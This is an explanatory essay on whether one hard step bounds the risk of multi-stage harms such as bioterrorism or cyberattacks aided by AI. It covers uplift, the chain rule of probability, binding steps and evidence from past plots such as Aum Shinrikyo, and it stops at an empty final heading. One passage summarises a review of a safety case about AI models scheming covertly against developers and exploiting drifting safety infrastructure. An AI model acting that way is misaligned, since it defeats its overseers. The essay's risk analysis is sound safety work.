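# When one hard step limits the risk of a multi-stage harm

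## What does it mean to say that one hard step bounds the risk?

Some of the gravest harms people could cause with modern technology, such as a biological attack or the takeover of a large computer network, take several steps, and an attacker must succeed at all of them. Weakest-link reasoning is the inference that such a harm is unlikely because one required step is hard. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because AI systems help more with some steps than with others. They are good at finding and explaining information, but so far much worse at supplying hands-on skill or guarded materials. If attackers mostly fail at a step where AI is of little use, the harm would still be unlikely even if AI helped them a great deal with the other steps.

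A harmless case has the same structure. Suppose an amateur photographer wants a picture of a total solar eclipse from the hill behind her house. She has to be on the hill with the right equipment at the right minute, which she manages one time in two. The sky has to be clear, which happens there on one day in ten at that season. She also has to get the exposure right in the short time available, which she manages two times in five. Her chance of a good picture is then one in fifty. If a perfect assistant made the planning and the exposure certain, her chance would rise to one in ten. More advice about cameras or timetables could not raise it further, because the sky would still be cloudy nine times in ten.

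### Pathways, actors and uplift

A pathway is an ordered set of steps that must all succeed for a harm to occur by a given route. The photographer's pathway has three steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common danger thresholds across AI companies, divides a biological attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion.

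Engineers use "AND-gate" for an arrangement in which every step must succeed and "OR-gate" for one in which any one of several alternatives is enough. The two are easy to confuse because an AND-gate often contains OR-gates. In Anterola and colleagues' model of the biological pathway, all six stages must succeed, but acquisition and delivery can each be done by several routes. Similarly, an intruder in their cyber model must gain a first foothold in the network, but can do so by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Each extra required step lowers the actor's chance of success, and each extra alternative raises it. So an analyst who treats a stage as one difficult task, when it is really a choice among several, will underestimate that chance.

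The threat actor is the person, group or state attempting the harm, and analysts describe actors by skill, money, time and access. A hard step is a required step at which a given kind of actor rarely succeeds. A novice may fail at a step that is routine for a government laboratory, so a claim that a step is hard is incomplete without the kind of actor it applies to. For biology, Anterola and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor, from a novice with basic scientific training up to a state programme.

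Uplift is how much AI increases an actor's chance of success compared with the tools available without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to estimate the corresponding change in risk. The developer first estimates the existing risk, without the AI assistant deployed, from how long it would take novices to cause the harm and how willing they are to spend that time. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant deployed, first without safeguards and then with them. The change in risk is the estimate with safeguards minus the existing risk.

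The result of such a calculation depends on the baseline, meaning what people could do without the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a model with standard tools such as internet search. It warns against comparing it with every other model already in circulation, since some of those lack adequate safeguards and can do significant harm. Companies also use different baselines. In the threshold language that Anterola and colleagues collected, OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI.

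A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A developer who believes attackers will fail at one particular step may build a safety case on that belief.

### The argument and its conditions

Weakest-link reasoning is much older than computers. In *Of Reasoning* (1785), Thomas Reid wrote that when someone reasons in several steps, the support for the final result is "no greater than that of the weakest link". Reid was writing about proof, but the same idea applies to chains of action. The weakest link sets an upper limit, and the whole chain may be weaker than that. Before the photographer had help, for example, her chance of success was one in fifty, although her weakest link set a limit of one in ten.

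Here, "ceiling" means the highest chance of harm per attempt that the hard step allows, reached when all other steps are certain to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, uses the word differently. It distinguishes AI that lowers barriers to entry from AI that raises the "ceiling of harm", which is a limit on the harm itself rather than on its probability.

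Applied to AI, weakest-link reasoning comes to this:

1. To cause the harm by a given pathway, a given kind of threat actor must complete every step in it.
2. At one of these steps the actor would rarely succeed, even if every other step were certain to succeed.
3. The actor has no other way to achieve what that step achieves, and no other route to comparable harm that avoids it.
4. AI does not make that step appreciably easier for the actor.
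5. Therefore, whatever AI does to the other steps, the actor's chance of causing the harm in any one attempt stays low.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it requires denying one of them. Premise 1 is true by the definition of a pathway. That leaves three empirical conditions: the step must bind, it must have no substitutes, and AI must be unable to help with it.

A binding step is a hard step that would keep the chance of harm low even if every other step were certain to succeed. If a hard step does not bind, help with the other steps can raise the chance of harm until it is no longer low. A step can be hard in practice without binding. Suppose the sky is always clear, but the photographer nearly always fumbles the exposure because she arrives late and flustered. The exposure is hard for her, but better planning alone would fix that, so it is not a binding step.

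What counts as a low chance also depends on the harm. One in ten is low for getting a photograph but would be appallingly high for a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two safety standards. Under the American aviation standard, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under the British nuclear standard, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. These are rates over time and a ceiling is a chance per attempt, so the figures do not transfer directly. But they give some idea of how small the chance has to be when the harm is large, and a step that defeats most attackers may still leave it much too high.

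A substitute is another way to achieve what the hard step achieves, or another route to comparable harm that avoids the step. If a substitute exists, the actor can use it, and the hard step's difficulty then limits only the route the actor has abandoned. The photographer, for example, could drive to a hill with better weather. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides a less obvious example, in which the model takes the place of the threat actor. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its developers. The argument assumed that severe harm requires a model to have both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth. The reviewers listed their own pathways to severe harm, partly to find out whether any credible pathway could do without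 those two capabilities, since that would weaken the foundation of the case. One kind of pathway can begin when an organisation relies too heavily on AI and lets its safety infrastructure drift, which leaves weaknesses for a later model to exploit. That beginning does not seem to require any stealth from the current model.

If AI can make the hard step easier, the ceiling on risk rises as AI improves, so the step limits the risk only temporarily. No AI system can clear the sky over the photographer's hill, but a good enough forecasting system could tell her which other hill will have a gap in the clouds, and she would gain almost as much. So the argument can fail even if AI can't make the hard step easier, because AI can find a substitute for that step or make one easier. This is one reason to treat premises 3 and 4 separately and then check them together.

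Anterola and colleagues illustrate these conditions with a serious case, a biological pathway in which the barriers at acquisition, formulation and delivery are mainly physical or depend on hands-on skill. Large gains from AI at the ideation stage may therefore leave the chance of completing the whole pathway nearly unchanged. They call this the weakest-link argument and accept it in part. But they think that the alternatives within acquisition and delivery make it less protective than it looks, and that new tools are weakening the barriers, so they treat the reassurance as "a monitored, time-limited assumption". These objections concern premises 3 and 4. They grant that the barriers limit the risk at present, but say that nobody has measured every stage and that, for biology, the figures would be expert judgements with no record of comparable attacks to check them against.

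### Low risk, no uplift, and a ceiling

People who cite a hard step to defend an AI system may mean that the chance of harm is low, that AI does not raise that chance, or that AI cannot raise it above a certain limit. These claims are logically separate, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the photographer's example, a perfect assistant gives her a one-in-ten chance of success, so the ceiling claim is true. The claim that AI does not raise her chance is false, because the assistant multiplied it by five. Whether her chance is low depends on how much risk one will tolerate. Weakest-link reasoning supports the ceiling claim directly, and it supports the claim of low risk if the ceiling is low enough. It does not support the claim that AI adds nothing, which would follow only if AI did not affect the other steps, the actor was already nearly sure to succeed at them,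 or some step was impossible. Usually, an actor's present chance is below the ceiling, and AI can raise it.

How much that room matters depends on the absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a rise from one in a million to five in a million differs in absolute size from the photographer's jump, although both are fivefold.

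The claim that AI does not raise the chance of harm needs its own evidence, usually a comparison between people with the AI system and people without it. Anterola and colleagues cite a controlled 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans for biological attacks made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. That result covered only planning with the models of the time, so it does not rule out that later models could help more. It also does not show that the underlying risk was low, because the result would have been the same if both groups had produced equally viable plans.

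Comparisons of this kind have a further weakness when developers repeat them for each new model. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, and that each new model may then add little to the one before while the total risk climbs. "AI adds almost nothing" could therefore be true at every release even as "the risk is low" becomes false. The ceiling claim is attractive because a real ceiling would stop this climb. It is the only one of the three claims that covers models that do not yet exist, but it holds for them only if the hard step stays beyond their reach too.

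Some harms are hard to compare with the past. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add, which is their uplift. The paper notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, because without the AI there is nothing to lose control of. A claim about uplift means little in these scenarios, but it still makes sense to claim that the AI must get past some hard step.

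Decision-makers care about expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success per attempt times the harm per success. Even a sound ceiling limits only the chance of success per attempt. In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attacks as well as the success rate of some of them. If AI leads ten times as many people to try, expected harm can grow tenfold even if the ceiling stays the same.

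### Why a limiting step is attractive for general-purpose models

Millions of people will use a general-purpose model, and its developer cannot list all their uses beforehand. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the safety policy of the company behind the Grok models, acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate and model all the public's potential applications of an AI model. A developer therefore cannot test every route from such a model to serious harm. But if every route to a given harm runs through one step, the developer can study that step closely and worry less about the rest.

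The savings would be considerable because good tests are expensive. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing European regulators can fairly require under the EU's AI Act. They argue that an evaluation must consider the pathway from the model to the harm to be informative, and that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They propose starting with cheap tests in which failure is conclusive or nearly so. One of their examples, HonestCyberEval, gives a model the segments of code that contain planted vulnerabilities. A model that cannot exploit a flaw with this help is unlikely to do so in real conditions, where it would also have to find the flaw, so the regulator may be able to stop there. If the model succeeds, that is only weak evidence of danger, and more realistic and expensive tests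 are needed.

This resembles weakest-link reasoning, since a failure at one necessary step makes it unnecessary to examine the others. Both kinds of reasoning are weaker when something else can substitute for that step. Mougan and colleagues point out that their example tests leave out other classes of attack, such as breaking encryption, so a model's failure to find and exploit software flaws rules out one scenario but leaves those others open. These tests also measure what the model can do by itself, whereas the difficulty of a hard step depends on the person or group attempting it, who may have skills that the model lacks.

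A developer also cannot count on finding a suitable step. xAI looks for "critical steps", or bottlenecks, in major risk scenarios and puts safeguards on them so that its models will not help a user through. This use of the idea is slightly different, because a bottleneck in that sense is a good place to put an obstacle, whether or not attackers already fail there. The company had a list of such steps for biological and chemical weapons, drawn up with outside specialists. In December 2025, it was still trying to identify comparable steps that it could enforce for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

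## What does the arithmetic of a chain of steps guarantee?

Suppose an analyst has found a hard step and estimated its chance of success. Elementary probability is enough to work out what that estimate implies for the whole pathway, and one small example shows most of it.

An actor has a 0.5 chance of completing the first of three steps. Having done that, the actor has a 0.4 chance of completing the second, and having completed both, a 0.01 chance of completing the third, which is the hard step. Out of a thousand attempts, about 500 get past the first step, 200 past the second and two past the third. The chance of harm is therefore 0.002 per attempt. (The first two figures are the photographer's chances of being in place and of getting the exposure right. Only her sky is worse, with one clear day in a hundred.)

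The rule behind this calculation is the chain rule of probability. By definition, the chance of B given A is the chance that both happen divided by the chance that A happens. Multiplying both sides by the chance of A gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the vertical bar means "given". To bring in a third event, C, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same definition again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

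The same reasoning applies to four or more events, so the chance of completing a pathway is the product of each step's chance given that all earlier steps succeeded.

No probability is greater than one, so multiplying a number by a probability cannot increase it. The product therefore cannot exceed its smallest factor. In the example, the chance of harm stays at or below 0.01 as long as the third factor does, whatever happens to the first two steps. This limit covers only one pathway, and other routes to the same harm can add to the total chance.

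The hard step can come anywhere in the list. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to model cyberattacks and notes that the factors need not follow the order in which the attacker acts. But each factor is conditional on the ones before it in the list, so an analyst who rearranges the steps has to re-estimate the factors.

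### Conditional and unconditional figures

The derivation does not assume independence, which would mean that success at one step leaves the chance of success at the next unchanged. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018), a paper on the logic of uncertain arguments, makes this point after proving the rule, noting that if A makes B more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the probability of both.

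The error can be large. Suppose the analyst estimated each of the three figures separately, as the share of all would-be attackers who could do that step if assigned it. Half could do the first, 40% the second and 1% the third. Multiplying gives 0.002 again, but the true chance now depends on how the abilities overlap. If everyone who can do the third step can also do the other two, 1% of attackers can complete the pathway, five times the calculated figure. If nobody who can do the third step can do the first, nobody can complete the pathway. The same three figures are compatible with any chance from zero to 0.01.

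The upper limit holds in all these cases, because the people who can do all three steps cannot outnumber those who can do the hardest one. Assuming that the steps are independent does not change this limit, but it makes the estimate of how many people can do all three unreliable, along with the estimate of what AI adds. When the overlap is complete, help with the first two steps adds nothing, because everyone who can do the third step can already do the other two. An analyst who assumed independence in that case would have understated the present risk and predicted a fivefold increase that could not occur.

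Some overlap between steps seems likely in practice. Anterola and colleagues observe that a team able to complete the enhancement stage of a biological pathway is more likely to complete formulation, because both require the same tacit laboratory skill. Completing one step can also make the next less likely, for example when an actor spends so much money on the first that little remains for the second. Multiplying the separate probabilities then overestimates the chance of completing both.

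Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a common form of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that a forecaster considering a later stage has to assume that every earlier stage succeeded. His example, which appears on an Effective Altruism Forum page about *the multiple stage fallacy*, is the election analyst Nate Silver's list of six things Donald Trump needed to do to win his party's nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to less than 2% for all six. After Trump had got past the first four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of his getting past the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky allows that a low initial figure might not have been crazy. But he thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by imagining the candidate he originally expected, rather than the stronger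 candidate who would have won the early stages.

His second complaint is about the number of stages. The Alignment Forum's page on the *multiple stage fallacy* quotes him as saying that a forecaster who avoids confident-sounding figures can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero by breaking it into enough stages. Ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11, although none of them looks hard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has two rules that reduce this danger. The modeller leaves out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary, and steps whose causes of failure an earlier step already covers, because counting the same obstacle twice makes the product too small.

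Neither complaint refutes the chain rule, which holds whatever figures one uses. Both complaints also affect a ceiling less than a full estimate, because a ceiling depends on only one factor, so splitting the easy part of a pathway into twenty steps does not lower the ceiling.

Estimating conditional probabilities is harder than writing down the formula. Murray and colleagues simplify the task by asking experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded, not that every earlier step did. This shortcut is exact if an attacker can complete each step only after completing all the earlier ones. They also make each estimate conditional on the AI's benchmark score, which accounts for some of the tendency of steps to succeed or fail together. For the same reason, Anterola and colleagues estimate each stage of their biological pathway separately for each tier of actor. But they leave open whether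 experts' answers capture the dependence between stages, and they neglect that dependence in their cyber model, which uses the same formula.

### How far risk can rise below the ceiling

Suppose AI makes the first two steps of the example certain and leaves the third unchanged. The chance of harm per attempt becomes 1 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.01. That is five times the original risk, though still within the ceiling set by the third step.

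If the hard step's chance is *h* and the product of all the other factors is *q*, the chance of harm before AI is *q* × *h*. It rises to *h* if the other steps become certain, so the chance of harm can grow by a factor of at most 1/*q*, whatever the value of *h*. In the example, *q* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is a factor of 5.

Since *h* cancels, the amount by which AI can multiply the risk depends on the actor's chance of getting through the other steps, not on the difficulty of the hard step. If the third step succeeded one time in a million, the ceiling would be ten thousand times lower, but relieving the other two steps would still multiply the risk by five. If there were six other steps at 0.5 each, the risk could rise 64-fold. If the actor already had a 95% chance of getting through all the other steps, the risk could rise by only about 5%.

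Murray and colleagues use similar reasoning to save work. One of their models needed fifty estimates from each expert, so they did not ask about factors whose chance of success without AI was already at least 85%. Making such a step certain could raise the total by at most about 18%. Leaving out one factor is therefore sensible, but the omissions compound. With five steps at 85%, making all of them certain could more than double the total.

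The multiplication also means that a given proportional change has the same effect at any step. Raising the probability of the first step from 0.5 to 1 doubles the chance of harm, and so does raising that of the hard step from 0.01 to 0.02, though the first change is fifty percentage points and the second is one. An error of several points at an easy step therefore has little effect on the estimate, but an error of one point at the hard step may distort it as much as an error of fifty points at the first.

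### Attempts and harm per success

The ceiling applies to one attempt. If actors make ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes in the example is 0.02 a year before AI, or one every fifty years. If AI makes the first two steps certain, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If AI also encourages more people to try, or lets the same people try more often, and attempts rise to a hundred a year, the expected number is one a year, which is fifty times the original figure even though the hard step is unchanged.

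A hundred attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, would produce an average of one success a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 63%, because some years would have two or three successes and others none. Even if they are not independent, that chance cannot exceed the number of attempts times the ceiling on each attempt's chance of success. With a 1% ceiling, the limit is 10% for ten attempts, but it reaches 100% for a hundred and so rules nothing out.

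Whether a 1% ceiling is reassuring depends on how often people try. Suppose we tolerate an expected 0.0001 successes per year, borrowing the figure of one in ten thousand per year from the British nuclear standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite. A 1% ceiling on each attempt's chance of success would meet that tolerance only if there were no more than one attempt per century.

Expected harm also depends on a third quantity, the harm per success. If each success costs $10 million, the three cases above have expected losses of $200,000, $1 million and $10 million a year. If AI also allows attackers to take on targets worth twice as much, the last figure becomes $20 million. Limiting total risk therefore requires limits on attempts and on harm per success, as well as the hard step.

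AI could plausibly affect both the number of attempts and the harm per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI can increase the first by making attacks more tempting and the second by making them quicker. In the cyber models that Murray and colleagues built this way, no single quantity dominated the increase in risk. Anterola and colleagues raise the possibility that, if AI systems carry out attacks by themselves at machine speed, the number of attempts may come to depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. If one person could launch thousands of attacks, it would no longer be safe to expect few attempts at a given harm just because few people wish to cause it.

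### Who reaches the hard step

The arithmetic so far applies to actors who are all alike. Real would-be attackers differ greatly in skill, so an average over them can be seriously misleading.

Suppose a hundred people each make one attempt. Ninety-nine are novices who would succeed at the hard step 0.1% of the time if they reached it. The other is an expert who would succeed 50% of the time. The average chance of success at the hard step is (99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.5) / 100, or about 0.6%. An analyst who knew only this average would call the step very hard.

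But suppose that an earlier step stops all the novices and never stops the expert. Everyone who reaches the hard step is then an expert, with a 50% chance of success there. The chance of harm per attempt is 1% (the share who reach the step) times 50%, or 0.5%. An analyst who multiplies the 1% by the average success rate of 0.6% gets 0.006%, which is more than eighty times too low. This is again the error of multiplying unconditional figures, but here it comes from the mixture of novices and experts, and the steps might still be independent for each person.

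Suppose AI makes the earlier step certain for everyone in a mixed group of a hundred people. All of them now reach the hard step, and the expected number of successes rises by about 20%, from 0.5 to 0.599. The success rate among people at the hard step falls from 50% to 0.6%, although nobody has become worse at it. Anyone using that rate to measure danger would conclude that the step had become much harder, even though total risk had risen.

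In the fivefold example, the 0.01 describes actors who got past the two earlier steps by their own ability. If AI helps weaker actors through those steps, their chance at the third may be lower than 0.01, and the risk would then rise by less than a factor of five. The calculation should therefore use the chance of success at the hard step for the people who would reach it with AI's help.

Without help at the hard step, a person picked at random from these hundred has, on average, at most a 0.6% chance of success. This limit does not apply to the expert individually, and it holds for the group only while the mix of experts and novices stays the same. Replacing one novice with a second expert nearly doubles it, to 1.1%. Most of the risk in this group comes from one person, so whether a second expert might join matters more than anything that happens to the novices.

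The remedy is to apply the chain rule to each kind of actor separately, multiply each probability of success by the number of attempts that kind makes, and add up the resulting expected successes. Analysts should also estimate the harm per success separately for each kind, since the people most likely to succeed may also aim at the largest targets. Sorting actors into tiers, as Anterola and colleagues do, removes much of the problem, but a smaller version remains because skill still varies within each tier.

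### Repeated tries by one actor

An actor who fails at the hard step may be able to try again. How much retrying helps depends on why the step is hard, and it can vary widely even when the first try has the same 1% chance of success.

| Why the first try succeeds 1% of the time | Chance of success within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One actor in a hundred has the necessary ability and always succeeds; the rest never do | 1% | 1% |
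| Every try is a separate gamble with the same odds | 9.6% | 63% |
| There are a hundred options, one of which works, and the actor goes through them in turn | 10% | 100% |

An actor who learns from each failure could do better still, because the 1% would then apply only to the first try. But a failure may use up something scarce or alert the authorities, which could prevent a second try.

An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as one attempt. Suppose the actor in the running example can try the third step ten times without redoing the first two, and that the tries are independent. The factor for the third step is then 9.6% rather than 1%, and the chance of harm per attempt is about 1.9% before AI and 9.6% after it. The chain rule is still correct, but a ceiling based on the success rate of a single try is almost ten times too low. Murray and colleagues allow for repeated tries by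 letting one factor represent the combined result of using the same tactic several times.

If failure sends the actor back to the beginning, help with the easy steps still gives the actor more tries at the hard one. Before AI, only one start in five reaches the third step, which is the hard one. An actor with time for fifty starts would get about ten tries at it, and would have roughly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first two steps are certain, all fifty starts lead to a try, and the chance rises to about 40%. If AI also makes each start quicker, the actor can make more of them, which raises the chance further.

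### Uncertainty about the hard step's own figure

Nobody knows the hard step's exact chance of success. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that it is 1%, but sees a 10% chance that the step is much easier than it looks and has a success rate of 30%. For a single attempt, the right figure is the average weighted by these beliefs, which is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, or 3.9%. This is nearly four times the analyst's best guess, and most of it comes from the unlikely 30% case.

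If the analyst is wrong about how hard the step is, the error affects every attempt. Over a hundred attempts, the expected number of successes is 3.9, but the actual number is unlikely to be close to that. There is a 90% chance that the step is hard and about one attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that it isn't and about thirty succeed. A decision-maker who would find thirty successes intolerable should pay more attention to the second case than to the average.

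Combining best guesses across several factors is unsound for a related reason. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that experts asked for an estimate tend to give the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average when the possible values extend much further above it than below it. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they fit a curve whose average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. If there could be anywhere from 5 to 100 attempts a year and 10 is most likely, the average is about 24. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the average gives 0.24 expected successes a year, while the most likely value gives 0.1.

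Each simulation then takes all its factors from one expert, because mixing experts' figures step by step can understate the risk and produce a pathway that no expert believes in. For example, two experts might disagree about a pathway with two steps, where one gives each step a 10% chance of success and the other gives each a 90% chance. Averaging their figures for each step gives 50% and 50%, and so a 25% chance for the whole pathway. But the experts' own figures imply chances of 1% and 81% for the whole pathway, which average 41%.

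Tests can narrow the uncertainty, but only slowly when the chance of success is small. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an AI model that completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two runs out of ten. The observed success rate is 20%, with a statistical interval of roughly 3% to 56%. Even if the true success rate were 26%, ten runs would all fail about one time in twenty. To support a ceiling of 1% to the same standard, a tester would need about three hundred independent runs, all of them failures. The runs would also have to be by the kind of actor the ceiling is meant to cover, because failures by novices are hardly any evidence about experts.

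## How can one tell that a step is truly binding?

One can test whether a step is binding by supposing that every other step is solved and asking how often this actor would still fail. The photographer's need for a clear sky is binding, since even a perfect assistant could not remove the clouds. Choosing the right exposure is not a binding step, because she would get it right two times in five if she were on the hill in good time and the sky were clear.

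The answer depends on how long the actor keeps trying and on what "solved" means. The actor might have good instructions for the other steps, or someone might hand over the finished results. The second meaning is the right one because a ceiling assumes that the other steps are certain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) studies individuals and groups of up to five people who might try to start an epidemic. It estimates a laboratory success rate in almost this form, as the chance that a person, at a given level of effort, could make a known virus with the equipment already in hand and no interference from the police. The rough figures are 20% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 1% for people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 0.1% for others. Righetti rates the evidence for this quantity as low and notes that experts disagree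 about it.

### Trials and expert estimates

The most direct evidence would come from a trial of the single step, in which the organisers supply everything else and count how many people of a given kind succeed. Righetti describes a possible trial in which science graduates attempt a laboratory task over three months, and a ten-percentage-point rise in the success rate due to AI would be a warning sign. The success rate itself matters more than the rise for the counterfactual test, and a small trial leaves that rate uncertain. Even if all fifty participants in a trial fail, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

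The length of the trial matters too. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. So a three-month trial would run longer than most attackers would keep trying. But the few who persist for a year or more probably have the best chance of success, and the trial would provide little evidence about them.

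Experts can give estimates for steps that nobody could try out, but their estimates may differ widely. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey, of RAND, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times that with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and arrived at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one late laboratory stage is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

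Some of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Montague multiplied three fractions: one person in ten has the knowledge for the late stage, one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and one person in a hundred has long, unsupervised access. That leaves one person in ten thousand. If each fraction is a share of the whole group, multiplying them assumes that they are independent, but people who know how to do the work probably tend to have jobs where the equipment is. If the three groups overlapped completely, one person in a hundred would remain, or 4,000 to 7,000 people, which is close to Sharkey's academic estimate.

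### What failed attempts leave out

One advantage of studying past attempts is that the people involved really meant to cause harm. But most attempts end early, and these provide no evidence about the steps they never reached. Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before the event of interest could have happened. If the photographer has arrived late for every eclipse so far, we can't learn from her record how often she gets the exposure right.

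Suppose an analyst has records of a hundred failed attempts at a harm with four steps. Seventy attackers gave up during the first step, 25 failed at the second, and five failed at the third. These records provide no evidence about the difficulty of the fourth step, which nobody reached, and little about the third, which only five people attempted. Even if people succeeded at the third step 45% of the time, five attempts would all fail about one time in twenty.

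Most attempts ended at the first step, but that also doesn't show that the step binds. The seventy who gave up might have found it impossible or lost interest. If they had got through it, their success at the later steps would have depended on abilities that nobody has observed.

Actual records are much thinner than this. Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017 in which non-state actors were involved with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, partly because most scholarship on the subject relied on theory or a handful of prominent cases. START (2025), a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, suggests that we may learn more about terrorists' capabilities from abandoned and failed plots than from successful attacks. That seems right for the steps the plotters reached, provided someone recorded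 why they stopped. The supply of such records is now at risk. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, report that the US government stopped funding the university's data project in 2024, and that the team still collects data but can no longer maintain the database.

### Rare because difficult, or because few people try

According to Olvera, the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was the anthrax letters of 2001. One explanation is that biological weapons are hard to make. Another, which she also draws from practitioners, is that they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a spreading virus, and for almost any practical purpose a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

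Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), make a similar argument about states. They count only about two dozen countries that have organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with at most ten active at once. They think so few states have pursued these weapons mainly because they have been of little military use, and partly because of international norms. On this view, recent advances in biology have made little difference, because technology was not what held states back.

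Intent is separate from the steps in the pathway because it affects the number of attempts, whereas a binding step limits each attempt's chance of success. If there have been few attacks because few people tried, anyone who does try could still have a high chance of success. We would learn almost nothing about that chance from two serious attempts that failed, but a great deal from two thousand. So someone who explains the rarity of attacks by a lack of interest cannot also use it as strong evidence for a hard step.

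The two explanations are also hard to separate. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. If difficulty puts people off, making the work easier could increase both the chance of success and the number of attempts. Low military usefulness may have a technical cause too. Cross and Carus note that most state programmes had fewer than a hundred staff and never possessed effective weapons. They would presumably reply that states with the means to do better chose to spend their money on other things. Counting programmes won't settle this, because a government would have stayed out whether it expected to fail or saw no use for the weapons.

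### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a rare case in which lack of intent was plainly not the obstacle. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. In the preceding years it had tried to produce and spread two biological agents, apparently without harming anyone. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons and kept trying after repeated failures. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, the second edition of a 2011 report, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) draw on the accounts of key insiders to describe the difficulties the cult met.

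Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult most probably never obtained an organism capable of causing harm. But he calls its failure "over determined". Even with a suitable organism, the cult would probably have struggled to cultivate it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves during production and release. Even if they had avoided this, their crude methods would have sickened few people outside the cult.

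Under the counterfactual test, more than one step can be binding for the same actor. If the cult had solved everything except obtaining a harmful organism, it would still have failed, so that step was binding. If Bleek is right, the cult would also have caused few casualties had it solved everything except dispersal, so dispersal was probably binding too for an attack meant to kill large numbers. An analyst who looks for a single binding step is likely to stop at the first.

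The evidence is weaker for the later obstacles. Several cult members accidentally exposed themselves to the material and reported no ill effects, which is a good reason to think it was harmless. The cult also attempted production and release, so investigators could see how crude its methods were, but nobody could observe how a harmful agent would have fared. The evidence on these later steps is therefore partly censored.

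It is also unclear how far the case applies to other groups. Bleek thinks the cult's struggles had as much to do with its often bungling approach as with the inherent difficulty of the work. A more careful group with the same money might have got further. Some interruptions had nothing to do with difficulty. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. If the record showed only that the programme had stopped, this would look like a technical failure.

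The most useful comparison may be between the cult's own chemical and biological programmes. Its chemists produced sarin that killed people, although several of its other chemical attacks failed. The two programmes had much the same motive, money and leadership, so the difference in their results was probably due to the work or the people who did it. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow the recipe.

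### Skill and organisation

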